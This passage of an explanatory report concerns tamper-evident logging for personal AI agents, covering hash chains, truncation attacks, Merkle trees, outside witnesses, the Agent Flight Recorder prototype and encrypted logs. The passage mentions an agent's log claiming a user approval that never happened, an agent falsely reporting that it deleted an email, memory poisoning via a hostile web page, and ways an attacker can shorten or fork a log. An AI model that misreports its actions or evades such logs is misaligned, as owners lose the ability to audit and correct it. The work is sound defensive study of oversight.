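| 41 to 60 | Yes | Yes |

Nothing protects entries 41 to 60, because the attacker controls what the machine writes from entry 41 on. Schneier and Kelsey state this limit at the outset. Their method preserves the entries written before the takeover, so the owner can see how the attacker got in.

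The verifier must check every tag, because the last tag can be valid even when an earlier entry has been changed. The tag on entry 60 covers *h*₆₀, which depends on all 60 entries. But Ma and Tsudik show that an attacker with the stolen key can edit entry 35, recompute the hashes up to *h*₆₀, and make a valid tag for entry 60. Checking the tag on entry 35 reveals the edit, because the attacker could not recompute that tag.

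Suppose entries 36 to 39 show the installation of a malicious skill. If the attacker removes only those four, the next entry moves into position 36 and needs a tag made with *k*₃₆, which no longer exists on the machine. But the attacker can delete everything from entry 36 onwards, which is called a truncation attack. The 35 remaining entries have correct hashes and tags, and the log looks as if the agent did nothing afterwards.

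Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to notice missing entries. Ma and Tsudik object that it can do so only if it knows how many entries to expect. Missing entries would be easy to notice if a machine logged one every minute, but most systems write to the log only when something happens.

OpenClaw's heartbeat, which wakes the agent every 30 minutes, could help reveal a shortened log. If the runtime recorded each heartbeat, a log that ended at two o'clock would look suspicious by three. The attacker couldn't add false heartbeats to the shortened log without *k*₃₆. However, heartbeats often failed to run in Shapira and colleagues' study, so a gap would sometimes be a false alarm.

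Schneier and Kelsey also end each log with a special closing entry and then erase the last key. After that, nobody can shorten the log without detection. An agent that runs continuously could close its log each evening and start a new one, so that someone could shorten only the current day's log undetected.

The simplest remedy is to keep a record of the latest hash and entry number outside the machine. If the machine sends these to the owner's phone after every ten entries, the phone has *h*₃₀ when the attacker arrives. The attacker can still remove entries 31 to 39 unnoticed, but the owner can detect the removal of any earlier entry. Sending the hash more often leaves fewer entries exposed, so *AuthGuard-R* suggests sending it after every privileged action in high-risk uses.

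Ma and Tsudik's own solution needs no outside record. The machine folds each new tag into one combined tag for the whole log and erases the individual tags. An attacker can't remove entries from the combined tag, so a shortened log no longer matches it. But checking a single entry then requires the entire log.

Schneier and Kelsey note that their problem disappears if the machine has a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine, because it can send each log entry there immediately. They had smart cards and other rarely connected devices in mind. Most personal agents are online whenever they act, if only to reach their model. An owner should therefore first have every entry copied to storage that the agent can add to but not delete from. Forward integrity then protects any entries that were written but not yet sent when an attacker took over.

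None of these methods prevents log deletion on the agent's own machine. Schneier and Kelsey note that preventing it requires hardware that can't erase what it records, such as a write-once disk or a printer, and that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

Checking an old entry in a long hash chain is slow because it means processing every entry between that one and the latest hash. A Merkle tree avoids this. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, illustrates one with four records. A program hashes each record, hashes the results in two pairs, and then hashes the two new values together. The final value, called the root, depends on all four records.

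Someone who has the root can check record 1 using only the hash of record 2 and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. Doubling the size of the log adds one value to the proof, so a log of 80 million entries needs about 27 values. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares a 3 KB proof from its prototype, for a log of this size, with the 800 MB that a hash chain might require.

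The saving hardly matters for one person's agent, which may make a few hundred tool calls a day, but it matters more to a company that runs agents for millions of people. An owner can also prove that one entry is in the log without revealing the others, which helps with privacy.

Forward integrity depends on the machine being honest until an attacker seizes it, but Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the start. For example, a company whose agent has made an expensive mistake might fork the log, keeping two versions and showing one to the customer and the other to a regulator. Each version is internally consistent, so checking only one doesn't reveal the fork.

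The company publishes a signed root with each new entry, and outside witnesses have to exchange and compare these roots to expose a fork. They can also demand a short proof that the newest version of the log contains the older ones unchanged. At least one witness must be honest. For a personal agent, the witness could be the owner's phone, a relative's computer or a public service. It needs to store only roots and entry numbers, which reveal nothing about the owner's emails.

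### Who writes the log and who can read it

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented case to show why the agent should not be the only one keeping records. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log contains an email to a press address, with a note that the user confirmed it in the chat. The mail gateway's log shows that the email went out with the same attachment, but the server that issues approvals has no record of approving it. If that server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim, although the agent's log seemed to support it.

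The server's log for the hour when another email in the example was sent was lost when the firm moved its storage, so nobody can establish whether the approval existed, however well the agent protected its own entries. One counterexample is enough to disprove the firm's claim, but confirming it requires evidence that the records include every email. That evidence has to come from something all the emails pass through.

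The best component to write a personal agent's log is a separate gateway, like the one in Kodathala and colleagues' design for approvals. The gateway records the call that actually ran, whereas the agent can only supply its own account. The owner can compare the log with records that neither the agent nor the gateway writes, such as a bank statement. The sent mail folder is weaker evidence because an agent with access to the mailbox may be able to delete messages from it.

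From 2 December 2027 at the earliest, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. An agent that books restaurants is unlikely to count as high-risk, so its owner will depend on what the company chooses to record.

The machine that writes the log only needs to encrypt entries, not decrypt them, so the owner can keep the decryption key on a phone, out of the agent's reach. Losing the phone would then make the log unreadable just when the owner may need it, unless the owner keeps a second copy of the key offline.

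Anyone who holds *k*₁, the starting key of a MAC-based log, can forge every entry. If either the company or the customer holds it, the other has no reason to trust the log in a dispute. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the key that verifies a signature can't be used to create one. Ma and Tsudik describe signature-based versions of forward integrity, in which private keys are replaced and the old ones deleted in the same way.

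### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine most of these techniques in a working prototype. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and stores eight kinds of information:

- the action the model proposed
- the rules that software checked it against, and the result
- any human approval, including the prompt the person saw
- the command that actually ran
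- its effects
- the documents and tool results the agent had used
- the versions of the agent, its tools and its skills
- any other agent that delegated the task

The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some providers may forbid logging it. An investigator can therefore see what the agent read before a bad payment, but not its written reasoning for making the payment.

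A hash chain links the entries, and every 100 entries form a batch with its own Merkle tree. If *M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, the recorder computes

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

and publishes *R*ₜ on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Because each value includes the previous one, a missing batch is as obvious as a missing entry in a chain. The ledger receives only these 32-byte values and never the entries themselves.

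Recording an entry took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain text log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Closing a batch took around 30 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the time a model takes to respond. Using measured usage and assumed fees, Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated that publishing 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

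Smaller batches add overhead but leave less of the recent history exposed. At one action per second, a batch of 100 fills in under two minutes. A personal agent that made 1,000 tool calls a day would take more than two hours to fill one, so publishing at fixed times or after each important action would be better.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions and measured how often the checks detected it:

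| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a second version (fork) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle trees caught these changes because the recorder had already committed to the last entry's hash when it closed the batch.

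The first three rows overstate how well the unpublished versions detect tampering. The hash chain could detect an edit only because the simulated attacker left the later hashes unchanged. An attacker who controlled the machine could recompute those hashes and the Merkle trees to produce an altered but consistent log. The last row shows this attack, which only publication detected. The detection figures also assume that a copy of the log exists elsewhere. Without one, the published values would show that a log had existed but could not be used to recover its contents.

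Most of the test data was synthetic. The researchers replayed only 38 real actions, all from a coding agent, and used them to test speed, not detection. They did not test alternatives to a blockchain, such as a timestamping service that signs each hash. They say such a service may be cheaper and simpler when both sides can agree on one in advance. An owner and the company that runs the agent can usually do so, which makes a blockchain worth using mainly for disputes with strangers, such as another person's agent.

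### What trusted hardware can attest

Agent Flight Recorder does not aim for a complete log. If an action bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for it and the hashes still match. For example, an agent that also has the mailbox password can send mail without the log recording it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's administrator cannot access. The hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, that contains a hash of the program running in that environment. An owner, or an expert acting for many owners, could compare this hash with that of the published gateway to confirm that the company had not secretly switched off the recording. The researchers have not built this part yet.

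An attestation identifies the program that is running, but the owner still has to make sure that this published program records every action and that the agent has no other route to the mailbox. Someone who steals the hardware's signing key can produce false attestations, and information can leak from the protected area in ways its designers did not foresee. An attested gateway would accurately record a deceived agent's payment to a thief, but it would also carry out the payment unless it had rules against it.

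### A log of the owner's life

A log detailed enough to reconstruct an attack contains the owner's requests, the emails the agent read, the medical letters it filed and the payments it made. Surapani and colleagues warn that this makes a complete log a high-value target. The log also holds messages from people who never agreed to be recorded. A coach's clone, for example, would build a file on every client who asked it for advice.

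One approach is to encrypt each entry separately. Agent Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each entry from the batch key. The owner can then give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand without helping the auditor decrypt the rest. But a court that compels the owner to hand over a batch key can read all 100 entries in that batch. Tool names and times also remain readable, so someone who steals the log could learn that the owner's agent used a payment tool at three in the morning.

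Encryption also makes the log harder to search. *Time-Scoped Searching of Encrypted Audit Logs* (2004) proposes letting an investigator search encrypted entries by keyword without learning more than the owner permits. The owner must decide what to permit before knowing what the investigator will need.

Deleting log entries after a few weeks limits what a thief can take, but it can also erase evidence of a slow attack. In Forcepoint's example of the false travel provider, the assistant read the hostile page a month before the memory had any effect. A three-week log would show the bad recommendation but not where it came from. A reasonable compromise is to delete the text of emails early and keep a short record of each payment, settings change and new memory, including its source, for much longer.

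Authorized deletion also has to be distinguishable from tampering. The log can keep an entry's hash after its contents are deleted, so the chain remains intact. Crosby and Wallach designed a log whose keeper can delete old entries under an agreed rule and also prove that no others were deleted. In Agent Flight Recorder, deleting a single entry's key does not make the entry unreadable, because the batch key can recreate that key. To remove an entry, its owner must also have the encrypted text and every copy of it deleted.

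Limiting who can read the log is the easiest protection to add. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, a trusted machine gives each reader keys only for certain types of entry, so a technician could see error messages but not emails. The technician can't alter what they read, because the encryption keys don't reveal the keys that make the tags. But a reader with limited access can miss an attack that spans several types of entry, such as an email that led to a new memory and then to a payment. Someone has to be able to see all three, and for a personal agent that should normally be the owner.

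### Reading the log in time

A log can show an owner that the agent sent €4,000 to a stranger, but by then the money may be gone. The log can still help the owner dispute the payment, revoke the right credentials and find the entry in the agent's memory that caused the payment. All of this requires someone to read the log. Crosby and Wallach make the same point about tampering: "If the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected."

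Few owners will read hundreds of entries a day, so the log has to be easy to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one safety check in a plain text log, a keyword search returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. When the log had a separate field for each kind of information, the search returned only the relevant entry. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the queries, so a real investigation would probably go less smoothly.

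Software can also check the log continuously. Surapani and colleagues describe monitors that learn an agent's usual pattern of tool calls and flag departures from it. Too many false alarms would cause the same fatigue as too many approval prompts. A short daily list of payments, new recipients and changed settings might work better if the gateway compiles it, because an agent under an attacker's control could leave out the attacker's actions.

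Even a complete and unaltered log can mislead its reader. If an agent reports that it has deleted an email that is still on the server, the log will preserve the false report. The agent can also receive false information and record it. In one *Hearsay* test, a small program reported to the agent that a failed software test had passed, and the false result went into the agent's record. *Hearsay* took its independent evidence from a log of what the sandbox's operating system had done. Similarly, an owner can check the agent's report by opening the mailbox and looking for the email.

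A signed approval in the log has a similar limit. It proves that the signature was made with the owner's key but, as Surapani and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that the owner understood and intended the result.
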